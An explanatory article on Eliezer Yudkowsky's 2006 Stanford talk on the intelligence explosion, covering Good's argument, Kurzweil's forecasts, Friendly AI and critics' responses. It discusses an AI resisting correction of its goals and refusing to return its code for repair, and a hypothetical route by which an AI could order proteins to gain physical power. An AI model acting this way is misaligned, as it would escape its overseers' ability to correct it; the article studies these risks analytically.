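# Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2006 talk "The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion"

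## The 2006 Stanford summit and the ideas its audience knew

"The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion" is a talk that Eliezer Yudkowsky gave on 13 May 2006 at the first Singularity Summit, a one-day public conference at Stanford University. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small California nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that an artificial intelligence able to redesign itself could reshape the universe more than all human action until then. He said his own generation was responsible for shaping that process.

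The wording of this thesis comes from *The Explosion of Intelligence* (2007), a post on the blog Documenting the Coming Singularity that includes a video of the speech and quotes a passage from it. In the passage, Yudkowsky takes his central idea from a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. The summit's keynote speaker, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, had reached a much larger public with a different argument, based on exponential trends in technology.

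### Good's argument of 1965

Good held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory when he published his paper, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* reproduces the three-sentence passage that made the paper famous.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good left the next step implicit. If people built the first such machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to build something better than itself, and its successor could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which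 would leave human intelligence far behind, and he concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

Good also wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he did not show this in the passage. An explosion follows only if the gains do not shrink too fast from one generation to the next. Suppose the first redesign brings a gain *g*, and each later one brings *r* times the gain before it. The total gain has no limit if *r* is at least 1, but it can never exceed *g*/(1 − *r*) if *r* is below 1. If *r* is one half, for example, even an endless series of redesigns achieves no more than twice the first improvement. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, written years after the Stanford talk, Yudkowsky called this issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and identified it as the key one. He also agreed with an earlier author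 that hardly anyone had tried to treat Good's thesis formally.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good did not write the paper as a warning. He expected the first machine to consist of vast artificial neural circuitry, and he declined to guess how later machines would work, since other machines would design them.

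Yudkowsky's version differs in one detail. Good's machine designs other machines, but in the passage from the talk a sufficiently intelligent AI redesigns itself, becomes smarter, and does it again. This process, in which each improved version is better at making the next improvement, is usually called recursive self-improvement. The difference matters because an AI that rewrites itself might also rewrite its own goals.

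### What "singularity" meant

The conference was named after the singularity, a term with no settled meaning beyond a future break in history caused by either smarter-than-human intelligence or very fast technological change. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, had popularized the term in a 1993 essay. An attendee's blog post, *Is the singularity near?* (2006), quotes his forecast that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. In the essay, as reproduced in The Decoder's *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge calls superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would merely get a glut of technical riches.

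The summit's printed program defined the singularity much as Vinge had, as a hypothesized "event horizon" beyond which "our models of the future cease to give reliable answers". It tied this to the creation of superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. Kurzweil's own definition emphasized speed, describing a future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Singularity*, had described it as a merger between human and machine intelligence. The *San Francisco Chronicle*'s preview of the event, whose opening the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, used Vinge's word for Good's intelligence explosion, describing a point at which some form of intelligence gains the ability to rapidly improve its own programming.

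So a listener could accept one idea of the singularity and reject another. Many technologies in human hands might bring very fast change without any machine redesigning itself, and a self-improving AI might appear while other technologies were advancing slowly.

### Moore's law and Kurzweil's dates

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Writers often extend it loosely to computing power in general. At that rate, the increase is 32-fold in ten years, roughly a thousandfold in twenty and a millionfold in forty. Unlike Good's argument, the trend does not depend on a machine taking over the designer's job. It also gives people a way to put dates on the future, which Good's reasoning alone cannot do.

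Kurzweil applied the same kind of curve to much more than chips. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson lists economic output, the resolution of brain imaging, the number of Internet hosts and the cost of DNA sequencing among the things Kurzweil plots this way. Aaronson does not share Kurzweil's technological optimism, but he grants that Kurzweil knows every exponential curve eventually flattens.

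Kurzweil's dates appear in the summit's press release of 13 April 2006, which Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded to a mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, meaning that a human judge conversing with a computer in writing could not tell it from a person. He also predicted that by the 2040s "our civilization will be billions of times more intelligent". He said he based both forecasts on models he had used successfully for more than 25 years, but the release does not include the calculation.

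A fixed rate of doubling does not reach the second figure. If we treat intelligence as computing power and count from 2006, doubling every two years gives a factor of about three million by 2049, and doubling every eighteen months gives about 430 million. To reach billions, the doubling time itself has to shrink. The introduction to *Thought Experiments* (2005), an interview with Kurzweil in Asimov's Science Fiction, describes progress that doubles every eighteen months, then every twelve, then every ten. Equating computing power with intelligence is a separate assumption that the transistor record cannot support.

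The audience may also have known the word "takeoff", which refers to the passage from roughly human-level AI to far greater intelligence. Vinge had spoken about it at a conference in Palo Alto the previous September. Udell (2005) reports in *Accelerating Change 2005* that Vinge's soft takeoff is gradual enough to give humanity a chance to adjust. A hard takeoff is fast. Kurzweil's smooth curves suggest a soft takeoff, while Good's feedback loop could produce either kind, depending on how large each gain is and how long each redesign takes.

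### Friendly AI and the Singularity Institute

Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay good as the AI modifies itself. He was particularly concerned with the second condition. Outside the talk, Yudkowsky (2007) described his work as dealing with "the stability of goals in self-modifying AI", so that its builders would have some idea of the result. He told the *Chronicle* before the summit that the outcome could be "very, very good if we get it right", and just as bad otherwise.

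Yudkowsky pursued this work through the Singularity Institute, which he founded in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. From then until 2006, the Institute's stated purpose on its tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004, and the Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area early in 2005. In a drive that ended in February 2006, just before the summit, the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched $100,000 of donations. He joined the Institute's board of advisors the same month. Donations rose regularly from that year, according to *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of the tax filings. Until 2005 the Institute had paid Yudkowsky through research grants; from 2006 it reported its officers'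 pay as salary.

The Institute's stated aims were somewhat inconsistent. In the April 2006 press release it called itself a "research and public interest institute" and gave its main goal as ensuring the creation of beneficial AI. That same month, a reader named Kip Werking challenged Emerson in the comments under *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on Fight Aging!, a blog about longer healthy life. Werking asked why people who feared the singularity worked so hard to bring it about, and quoted the Institute's website, which still gave its mission as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". Emerson answered that some of the site was four or five years out of date. He wrote that the Institute intended to find out whether Friendly AI was viable and to build it only if the research results were good. He was not confident that an intelligence explosion would turn out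 well. Werking still saw a tension between the Institute's pessimism and its activism.

### The event and its organizers

The summit took place in Stanford Memorial Auditorium on a Saturday. Boing Boing's *Singularity conference at Stanford on May 13* (2006) lists the hours as 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. Entry was free with a reservation. An online event listing by michaelroyames (2006) put the seating at around 1,800, and according to a comment beneath it, the organizers offered places to the first 200 people on the waiting list.

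Attendance is less certain. Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* quotes a post that reported "1,800+ seats filled" and another 1,000 people on the waiting list. *Is the singularity near?* attributes the post to Kurzweil's publicist. The hall's capacity was also 1,800, so it is safer to read the figure as the publicist's claim that the hall was full than as a count of attendees.

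Accounts of who organized the summit changed over time. The press release names Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, an interdisciplinary degree program on people and computers, as host. It lists six co-sponsors:

- Clarium Capital Management, Thiel's hedge fund
- KurzweilAI.net, Kurzweil's website
- MINE, a San Francisco design studio
- the Singularity Institute
- the Stanford Transhumanist Association, a student group
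- United Therapeutics, a biotechnology company

The blog Fight Aging! called the Institute the principal driving force behind the event. Emerson replied that this was "partially accurate", but that it was a Stanford event organized by the Symbolic Systems Program, and the Institute was one of the co-sponsors.

Later documents give the Institute a larger role in the summit. By September 2007, IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007) was calling it the host of the 2006 event. A press release in *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008) names Emerson, Kurzweil and Thiel as founders of the conference, while the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) credits the Institute alone. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the page that now holds the recordings, lists the founders as MIRI, Kurzweil and Thiel.

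Separating the 2006 event from the annual series that grew out of it, which the Institute ran until it sold the conference in 2012, resolves some of this disagreement. Stanford was the formal host in 2006. It provided the hall and the web address, and Todd Davies, associate director of the Symbolic Systems Program, spoke for the event in the press release and shared the introduction with Emerson and Thiel. But Emerson's email understates his part. In the Foresight Institute's *Reserve now for Summit with Drexler, Kurzweil, Hofstadter, Thiel, Jurvetson, etc*, Christine Peterson, one of the speakers, thanked him beforehand for "putting it together", and Kurzweil's publicist wrote that Emerson had led the effort with Kurzweil. According to an unsigned comment under *Singularity Summit 2008*, the 2006 summit cost $110,000, all of it paid by the Institute and the sponsors. On this evidence, Emerson,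 the Institute's director, largely organized the summit, though it was held at Stanford and under Stanford's name.

### The program

Thiel and Emerson moderated. Besides Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, the announced speakers included the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the nanotechnology writers K. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson, the novelist Cory Doctorow, the futurists Max More and John Smart, and Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory. The writer Bill McKibben was scheduled to appear from Maine by life-size video link. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson was also announced, but MIRI lists no talk by him. Peterson had expected him to moderate a panel with Thiel.

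The press release listed a question for most of the speakers. Thrun was asked how AI then compared with human skills, in light of a recent driverless-vehicle race that his team had won. Drexler was asked whether nanoscale manufacturing systems could help build still more complex ones, a feedback loop much like Good's but for manufacturing instead of intelligence. Hofstadter was asked how likely it was that a vast network of "superminds" would eclipse or absorb humanity within a few decades. Kurzweil was asked whether the takeoff would be soft or hard, and how humans would stay in control.

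Yudkowsky's question was "How can we shape the intelligence explosion for the benefit of humanity?" It presupposes that people can influence an intelligence explosion, whereas Hofstadter's question was about how likely one was. The closing sentence of the passage quoted from Yudkowsky's talk also uses the verb "shape".

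## What the talk argued, step by step

The speech survives in several recordings. Boing Boing (2007) reported in May that the Singularity Institute had put full video and audio of the summit online. MIRI now lists fifteen recordings from the 2006 event, and Yudkowsky's is the only one with a transcript beside it. The talk also appears in a later index, *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*. In the comments there, one of the volunteers transcribing summit talks for the Institute in 2011 said they had condensed a talk by Nick Bostrom to about a third of its length. A summit transcript may therefore be a condensed version, so the audio is more reliable for exact wording.

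The following account is based on the April 2007 post in Documenting the Coming Singularity, not on the transcript or audio. The post summarizes the speech and quotes seven sentences as "a bit" from it. Those sentences run from the first premise to the final conclusion, which is unusual for an excerpt, so they may come from a written abstract. They are good evidence of what Yudkowsky meant to argue, but weaker evidence of the words he used on stage.

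### The wide scale of intelligence

According to the post, Yudkowsky began by saying that most people picture intelligence as a line from low IQ to high IQ. He proposed a much longer line, from the lowest life forms up to humans, on which all humans occupy a short stretch. People overlook the rest of the line because they deal socially only with other humans, who "as a species are far more intelligent than mice or lizards".

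Yudkowsky later drew this scale in an essay, *My Childhood Role Model*. One diagram shows a line with "village idiot" at one end and "Einstein" at the other. A second adds a mouse and a chimpanzee on the left, puts the idiot and Einstein almost side by side, and continues to the right past them. He argued that because both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, only minor adjustments separate them, while both differ much more in design from a chimpanzee.

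He very likely showed this diagram at Stanford. In the essay, he recalls that Douglas Hofstadter objected to it at the 2006 summit, saying that Einstein "should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, and he attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap. He had read about planet-sized artificial minds since he was twelve, so his own scale of intelligence extended far beyond Einstein. He conceded in the same essay that reasoning from fiction is a fallacy.

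A simpler explanation is that the line has no units. If distance on it measures differences in brain design, two humans belong close together, since evolution took millions of years to separate people from chimpanzees. But Einstein may be far from the village idiot if distance measures the range of problems a mind can solve, because the village idiot could not have begun to work out general relativity. Shared anatomy does not settle which measure to use, since mice also have a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and the same list of parts would put the mouse closer to Einstein.

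Most of the argument holds despite this objection, because the later steps require only that human minds do not span the whole range of intelligence, which is true on either measure. The stronger claim, that humans occupy a tiny part of that range, affects how much warning people would get. An AI moving steadily up Yudkowsky's scale would pass from the least intelligent human to the most intelligent almost at once, while on Hofstadter's version it would stay within the human range for much longer.

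### Intelligence as an underrated force

Yudkowsky concluded from the wide scale that people underrate intelligence. Money, strength or charm decides many contests between humans, so the importance of intelligence is easier to see when we compare humans with mice, which haven't built cities. His example was the rise of human general intelligence, which "enormously transformed the world", and he added that we may have seen only the beginning of its effects.

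In the blogger's bolder summary, Yudkowsky calls intelligence the most powerful force in the universe, one that manipulates its environment to suit its needs, and one of the last remaining mysteries in science. On his own website, he is slightly more careful and describes the brain as "some of the most powerful stuff in the known universe". The bolder version is hard to defend literally, because gravity and nuclear fusion have shaped far more of the universe than any mind has. It makes more sense if "powerful" means able to steer events, since no other known process can choose an outcome in advance and then find a way to bring it about.

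Yudkowsky gave further reasons elsewhere for why people underrate intelligence. In a five-minute talk in 2007, he observed that people use "intelligence" to mean book learning, such as calculus or chess, and contrast it with social skills, although those depend on the brain too. He wanted his listeners to think of humans as opposed to chimpanzees, and to forget about college professors. His MIRI essay *The Power of Intelligence* adds that people can picture how they would reach the Moon, cure smallpox or manufacture computers, but not one trick that does all of these things, so general intelligence seems less real to them as a power, even while they are using it.

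The human example does not show, though, how much power a further increase in intelligence would bring on its own, or how soon. In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a paper he drafted in the same year as the talk, Yudkowsky accepts that our brains are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago, when people had no writing, cities or engines. The difference between their world and ours must therefore come from something other than better brains, such as accumulated knowledge, larger populations and trade. Intelligence still made all of these possible, since a mouse in a library would learn nothing. An AI, however, would not have to start from nothing, because it could read what people had already written down.

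### An AI that redesigns itself

Yudkowsky then turned from natural minds to artificial ones. He described an AI with access to its own source code, the written instructions that make up a program. The AI could use that access to redesign itself repeatedly, an idea he credited to Good.

The recorded argument says little about why this would differ from ordinary human progress, but the 2006 paper explains it more fully. People improve themselves to a limited extent by learning and practising, and new discoveries help them make more discoveries. But they have never rewritten the brain, which produces those discoveries. An AI's equivalent of the brain is a program, so in principle the AI can modify the source of its own abilities.

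In a 2007 talk, Yudkowsky described the same loop with a human example. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence feeds back on itself. Suppose engineers invent a brain-computer connection that makes people considerably smarter. Those people will probably design the next generation, and the people who use that one will do a still better job on the third. He called an AI rewriting its own source code the purest case of this process. He compared the process to a pen balanced on one end, which falls the rest of the way once it tilts even a little.

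The comparison to a falling pen is questionable. The pen speeds up because gravity turns it more strongly the further it leans. Intelligence would speed up in the same way only if each redesign brought a larger gain than the last, which Good had also left unproved. Yudkowsky is more cautious in the passage from the Stanford talk, where he says only that a sufficiently intelligent AI "could" redesign itself.

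Being able to read source code also doesn't imply being able to improve it. Geneticists can read the entire human genome, but they cannot use it to design a cleverer person. The AI must therefore be "sufficiently intelligent" to improve its code, and the passage does not say how intelligent that is. A natural threshold would be the skill of the people who built the AI. Once it is as good as they are at designing AI, it can carry on their work without them. A weaker system might still speed up their research, but the cycle of improvement would depend on human researchers and move at least partly at their pace.

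### Moore's law and the argument of 1996

Neither the summary nor the quoted passage mentions Moore's law, though Yudkowsky may have brought it up on stage. The phrase "rapidly accelerating progress of AI", which sounds closer to Kurzweil, is the blogger's description of the speech. The recorded argument doesn't depend on Moore's law, because an AI could become more intelligent by finding a better design for its own program even if chips stopped improving.

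Ten years earlier his argument had depended on faster chips. The philosopher David Chalmers, in a 2010 paper on the singularity, quotes an essay of 1996 in which Yudkowsky started from the doubling of computing speed every two years. Yudkowsky treated this as two years of work by the designers. He then supposed that AIs of human ability take over the work and run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so they complete the next two years' worth of work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, and the one after that takes three. The total time is

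2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

On paper, computing speed therefore passes every limit within four years of the first human-level AI.

The sum stays finite only if every part of the work speeds up along with the computers. Suppose each new generation of chips also needs a fixed time *f* for manufacture, which faster thinking cannot shorten. Then *N* doublings take about 4 + *Nf* years, a total that grows without limit as *N* does. If *f* is three months, twenty doublings still make computers about a million times faster in about nine years, but their speed never becomes infinite.

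Both arguments contain a feedback loop, but in the 1996 version the same kind of mind runs faster, while in the 2006 version the AI becomes more intelligent by improving its own design. The wide scale of intelligence shows why Yudkowsky would prefer the later version, since a mouse that thought a thousand times faster would still have a mouse's mind. But the argument recorded from Stanford lacks the rate that the doubling trend had given him and the timetable he could work out from it.

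In later statements, Yudkowsky keeps the two ideas apart. He writes on his website that the kind of singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law". The page is undated, but it lists the five-minute talk of 2007, so its present form is later than the summit. He also calls everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", which includes the 1996 essay. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he separates Good's thesis from other writers' formulas for sharp speedups in economic or technological growth. The recorded argument of 2006 is consistent with this position, but the explicit remark about Moore's Law comes from the website, not the talk.

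### More than all human action so far

Yudkowsky then concluded that such a process could alter the universe "more than all human actions up to this point". He argued by analogy that because the step from other animals to humans changed the world enormously, a comparable step beyond humans could change it even more.

The comparison is less extreme than it sounds. Almost everything people have done has affected the surface of one planet, so an AI could exceed it with a single large engineering project elsewhere in the solar system. It is harder to know whether minds so far above ours are possible. We cannot tell from the gap between mice and humans alone. A cheetah runs far faster than a tortoise, but nobody could work out from that how much faster than a cheetah an animal might run. Engines beat the cheetah by a wide margin, and people learned this by studying engines rather than by comparing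 animals.

Yudkowsky fills part of this gap in the 2006 paper, where he writes that AIs have no special reason to climb the whole scale of intelligence and then stop forever "exactly on the human dot". This is a good argument against a ceiling at the human level. Human intelligence is the level evolution had reached when people began to build computers, and skull size and the body's energy supply limit a brain but not a data center. But the argument does not rule out a slightly higher ceiling. An AI might surpass every scientist and still not be as far above people as people are above mice.

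Yudkowsky came closer to showing that minds could be far more intelligent than ours in *My Childhood Role Model*, where he argued that the brain is poorly suited to science. Evolution adapted people to hunt deer and argue over shares of the meat, and they need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He calculated that if an important insight takes five minutes, sixteen waking hours a day leave time for 5,760 of them in a month. Nobody comes near that number, so a mind that used its time better could do far more than any human researcher. But the figure counts only thinking time, and many insights depend on experiments that a faster thinker cannot always speed up.

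An AI also needs some way to act on the world, and the recorded argument does not include one. In the 2007 talk, Yudkowsky gave a hypothetical example in which an AI works out how proteins fold, emails a DNA sequence to a commercial laboratory and has the resulting proteins delivered. The proteins assemble into a tiny machine, which builds another machine, and within days the AI has molecular nanotechnology, the ability to manufacture things molecule by molecule. Each stage is a separate assumption about biology, engineering or what a laboratory will agree to make, but the example shows how a program with only an internet connection might affect the physical world. If every such route were closed, even an extremely intelligent AI could act only by persuading or advising people.

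Together, these arguments justify the "could" in Yudkowsky's conclusion. They make it reasonable to expect that machines can surpass people, but they don't show by how much.

### From power to goals

The quoted passage ends with its only moral claim: "It is the responsibility of this generation to shape the intelligence explosion." The size of an event does not by itself make people responsible for shaping it. Nobody living is responsible for shaping the death of the Sun, for example. This generation has the responsibility only if the explosion comes soon enough for people now alive to influence it and their efforts make a difference to the result. Yudkowsky does not argue for either condition in the passage, but he addressed both in 2007. He expected technologies that improve on human intelligence "sometime in the next few decades", and he thought additional work could have a huge effect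 because almost nobody was paying serious attention.

There is little evidence of what the talk said about Friendly AI. The post uses the term once, to describe what Yudkowsky had been working on, and not in the summary of what he said. The quoted passage contains nothing about an AI's goals and no warning of disaster, and "reshape" and "shape" are neutral words. He may well have talked about goals, since his question in the press release he forwarded was about benefiting humanity. The record supports the claim that he asked his audience to take responsibility for the outcome, but not that he presented a worked-out case for Friendly AI.

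The 2006 paper explains the connection between power and goals with an example that the Alignment Forum's entry *giant cheesecake fallacy* reproduces. Someone reasons that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, and concludes that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The mistake is to infer what a mind will do from what it could do, without asking what it wants. People can make this mistake in both hopeful and fearful predictions, since an AI that is able to cure every disease or kill everyone will not necessarily do either.

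An AI's power raises the stakes, but its goals are the central problem for designers only if different AIs could want very different things. Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that they could. He said that all humans share one mental architecture and fill a small dot in the space of possible minds, while "AI" covers everything outside the dot. On this view, asking what AI will do is like asking what chemicals will do. A critic who believes that any sufficiently intelligent mind will arrive at good values would reject this argument and see much less need to shape an AI's goals.

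The goals would also have to last while the AI rewrites itself. Yudkowsky argues on his website that they could, using a story about Gandhi. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he does not want people to die. An AI that judges each proposed change by its present goals should likewise reject changes that would replace them. If that is right, the AI may keep the goals it has when it starts to improve itself, so people must get them right before then. This would explain why the responsibility falls on the generation that builds the AI.

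Gandhi knows what the pill does, but an early AI might be able to modify itself without being able to predict how the change will affect its goals, which could then drift. Yudkowsky restricts the argument to minds that can modify themselves precisely, and says it holds only "roughly speaking". His research program sought a formal theory of how a mind could modify itself, including the part that does the modifying. He would have had little need for such a theory if stable goals came automatically with intelligence.

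His view also depends on one AI getting far ahead of everyone else. He writes that the goals of "the first mind smart enough to self-improve" may determine the future of all intelligence that originates on Earth. If many AIs improved at a similar pace, or if people kept effective control of them, who owned the systems and how the owners dealt with one another could matter as much as any single AI's goals. Whether one AI could get that far ahead depends largely on how fast self-improvement happens, which he does not estimate in the argument recorded from Stanford.

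## How listeners, critics and the press responded

Few people responded in writing to Yudkowsky's talk itself. Douglas Hofstadter's objection to the scale of intelligence is known because Yudkowsky described it in a later essay. The April 2007 post in Documenting the Coming Singularity called Friendly AI "a worthy subject of study" and raised no objection to the argument. The post received no comments. Others who wrote about the event discussed the summit as a whole, the Singularity Institute or other speakers.

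Yudkowsky's late place in the running order may be part of the reason. *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* puts him tenth, near the end of an eight-hour day. The list probably follows the program, because it puts Hofstadter second, as two members of the audience remembered. More replies to Yudkowsky may survive in the audio of two panel discussions with audience questions, which MIRI lists without transcripts.

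### The *Chronicle*'s preview

Yudkowsky got more attention before the summit than after it. The opening of the *San Francisco Chronicle*'s preview, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, quotes only Yudkowsky and then mentions Kurzweil as one of the speakers.

The *Chronicle* defined the singularity by rapid self-improvement, and added that the resulting intelligence would be "so powerful that we cannot predict what it might do". The first half is Good's feedback loop, and the second is Vinge's horizon. The definition fits awkwardly with Yudkowsky's remark that the outcome could be very good "if we get it right", because people cannot get it right on purpose if they can predict nothing about what such a machine will do. Yudkowsky needed a weaker kind of unpredictability, in which people cannot foresee the machine's methods but can know its goals.

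### Hibbard's case for regulation

Three days before the summit, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard complained that no speaker would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. In *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) called for treaties on intelligent weapons and for regulation backed by a broad public movement, like those for the environment and consumer safety. He suggested James Hughes as a speaker. Hughes was not on the 2006 program but spoke at the second summit a year later.

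Hibbard also discussed the announced speakers' positions. He hoped Nick Bostrom would address regulation, and he thought Bill McKibben's wish to ban the new technologies completely was shameful and politically impossible. He wrote that Yudkowsky was clear about the dangers of AI but "equally clear about his contempt for any regulation". Hibbard believed the Institute meant to build the first AI itself and have it take over the world before governments could react. He thought this plan was very unlikely to work.

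"Contempt" is Hibbard's word, but Yudkowsky had certainly opposed regulation. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he expected that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". He also thought them unnecessary, because he believed the most advanced projects already tended toward Friendliness. Hibbard criticized both claims in 2003, and Yudkowsky replied on a mailing list in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He challenged supporters of regulation to name one specific, enforceable rule that would make a safe singularity more likely, and said nobody had ever done so. Hibbard (2003) answered in the same thread that his case rested on the high probability of unsafe AI without regulation, and that he did not claim to know exactly how to regulate.

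The challenge was fair to anyone proposing a law, but it did not show that no good law was possible. Yudkowsky had also moved on from the 2001 document by the time of the summit. In a paper drafted that August, Yudkowsky (2006) accepted that a strategy that depends on majority support can sometimes work, given decades to build a movement and make it a force in public policy. Hibbard wanted such a movement. By then, the two men disagreed more about whether there was time for regulation, and whether anyone knew what to require, than about whether it could ever help.

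In June 2006, three weeks after the summit, Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued about what to require of AI. Hibbard had proposed in 2001 that machines learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then make what the machines had learned the fixed goal of a more powerful AI. Yudkowsky asked whether such an AI might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognize happiness better than people do, so a picture would not fool it.

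Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that the AI would not be making a mistake by its own standards. Its trainers could correct it only on cases that came up while it was too weak to make molecular pictures. If its learned goal happened to count such pictures as smiles, the error would show only once the AI was powerful enough to make them in vast numbers, and by then they would outweigh the trainers' frowns. The AI would have no separate idea of what its builders had meant, so it would have no reason to hand its code back for repair.

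Hibbard pointed to a newer design in which the AI keeps updating its idea of happiness with the agreement of the people it recognizes. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. Continued updating would let people correct some errors, but only while the AI still treated their objections as corrections.

This technical dispute matters to the political one because, if Yudkowsky was right, a law requiring Hibbard's design would make a dangerous design compulsory. Yudkowsky complained that Hibbard seemed to regard Friendly AI as "a relatively easy theoretical problem" and the main issue as political.

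### Werking's question about delay

Kip Werking, whose exchange with Tyler Emerson appeared in the comments on Fight Aging!, had at first worried that members of the Institute were far too confident of a good outcome. Michael Anissimov, who knew the Institute much better, replied that "everyone is horribly afraid" of a disaster, and that its members spent much of their time arguing that the singularity was more likely to go wrong than right.

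Anissimov's answer made Werking's problem worse, because people who expect a disaster usually try to delay it. Werking asked why the Institute did not work on delaying the singularity, "even for a day". He had already offered one defense, that a careless group is less likely to get there first if a careful one succeeds sooner. Emerson added that somebody would probably achieve recursive self-improvement some day, so humanity would have to face the danger anyway.

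On those assumptions, a person can consistently fear the singularity and still hurry toward it, provided the careful group has a real chance of finishing first and its work does not help careless rivals more than it helps the group. The first condition was doubtful in 2006, since Emerson himself complained about the lack of money and researchers.

Werking accepted that somebody would probably succeed but denied that he should therefore act. He compared the singularity to the 2008 presidential election, which would happen whether or not he voted, and his vote would almost certainly change nothing. The comparison is weak because millions of people vote, while the Institute's website described those working on the singularity as "a tiny handful". One extra person can matter much more in a small field, if the work can affect the outcome at all. His question about delay was better, and Emerson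 did not answer it directly. The passage quoted from Yudkowsky's talk does not settle it either, because a generation could "shape" an intelligence explosion by postponing it as well as by building the first AI.

### Danger and plausibility on the same stage

Bostrom warned of disaster, a warning missing from the quoted passage of Yudkowsky's talk. In the transcript IEET published, he defined an existential risk as one that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He included badly programmed superintelligence among his examples. He thought the danger was easier to see in a very rapid takeoff but also existed in a softer one.

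Bostrom offered only a few estimates, which covered all existential risks, not only AI. He cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of 30 percent over 500 years, the astronomer Martin Rees's 50 percent over one century, and his own 25 percent. He admitted that the numbers were "grabbed from a hat, to some extent", and that people who think the risk is high are more likely to write books about it. But he argued that even a risk of 1 or 2 percent would deserve serious attention because so much was at stake.

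To explain why people neglected such risks, he described an experiment on saving birds from oil ponds. On average, people would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000, so a hundredfold increase raised the amount by only $8. The experiment supports Yudkowsky's view that people misjudge very large effects, but it is not evidence that an intelligence explosion will happen. Bostrom listed Friendly AI research among several things worth considering, and warned that an idea that seems good can increase the risk. He did not call for regulation of AI, as Hibbard had hoped.

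Hofstadter focused on whether Kurzweil's claims were plausible. According to *Short Attention Span Theater* (2006), a photo post from the day after the summit, he used his own cartoons to argue against Kurzweil's prediction that people would upload human intelligence to computers. An audience member recalled that he also objected to Kurzweil's talk of a "knee" in the exponential curve, where slow growth seems to turn into fast growth. This recollection is in the comments on *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter*, posted on the forum Hacker News by the user msg (2008).

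Hofstadter was right about the mathematics. Suppose technology grows as 2^*t*, where *t* counts the doublings. Ten doublings later the curve is 2^(*t*+10), or 1,024 × 2^*t*. This is the same curve on a different vertical scale, so redrawing the axes moves the apparent knee. Another commenter replied that a knee can still be meaningful if the units are. For example, Kurzweil forecast that a personal computer would match the power of a human brain by 2020. That threshold stays the same however the graph is drawn, but it comes from the comparison with the brain rather than the shape of the curve.

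This criticism does little to weaken Yudkowsky's recorded argument, which uses no growth curve. Hofstadter's objection about Einstein is more relevant because it concerns how quickly an AI would pass through the human range. In a 2008 interview quoted in Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*, Hofstadter also said that if Kurzweil's ideas came to pass, it "certainly would spell the end of human life".

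McKibben questioned whether success would be desirable. According to a live blogger whose posts Fight Aging! collected, McKibben criticized "the immortalitists" and said people should aim to live, not to live forever. He added that people were less happy than fifty years earlier. The blogger objected that technology need not have caused the decline, and that most futurists also cared about living well now. Both objections are reasonable, but neither answers McKibben's main question. Yudkowsky expected an excellent future if the AI had the right goals, but he would still have had to explain why people would find that future good to live in.

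### Reports from the hall

In *Is the singularity near?*, a blogger wrote that he went to Stanford intending to write about the summit, but afterwards "couldn't think of much very useful to say". He valued the talks by Kurzweil, Hofstadter and Sebastian Thrun. Thrun said little about the singularity and mostly described Stanley, his team's winning robot car, which he presented as the state of the art in AI. The blogger said Thrun was possibly correct about that.

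The blogger could not see "much 'science'" in the ideas he heard and agreed with Hofstadter that they needed more rigorous discussion. He thought Kurzweil might be the most rigorous speaker apart from Thrun, which ranks Yudkowsky lower without naming him. He also argued that debating whether the singularity would be good or bad is easy, while assessing what technology can do is much harder. That criticism applies to Yudkowsky's recorded argument, which describes what an AI "could" do and what people should do about it without estimating how hard such an AI would be to build.

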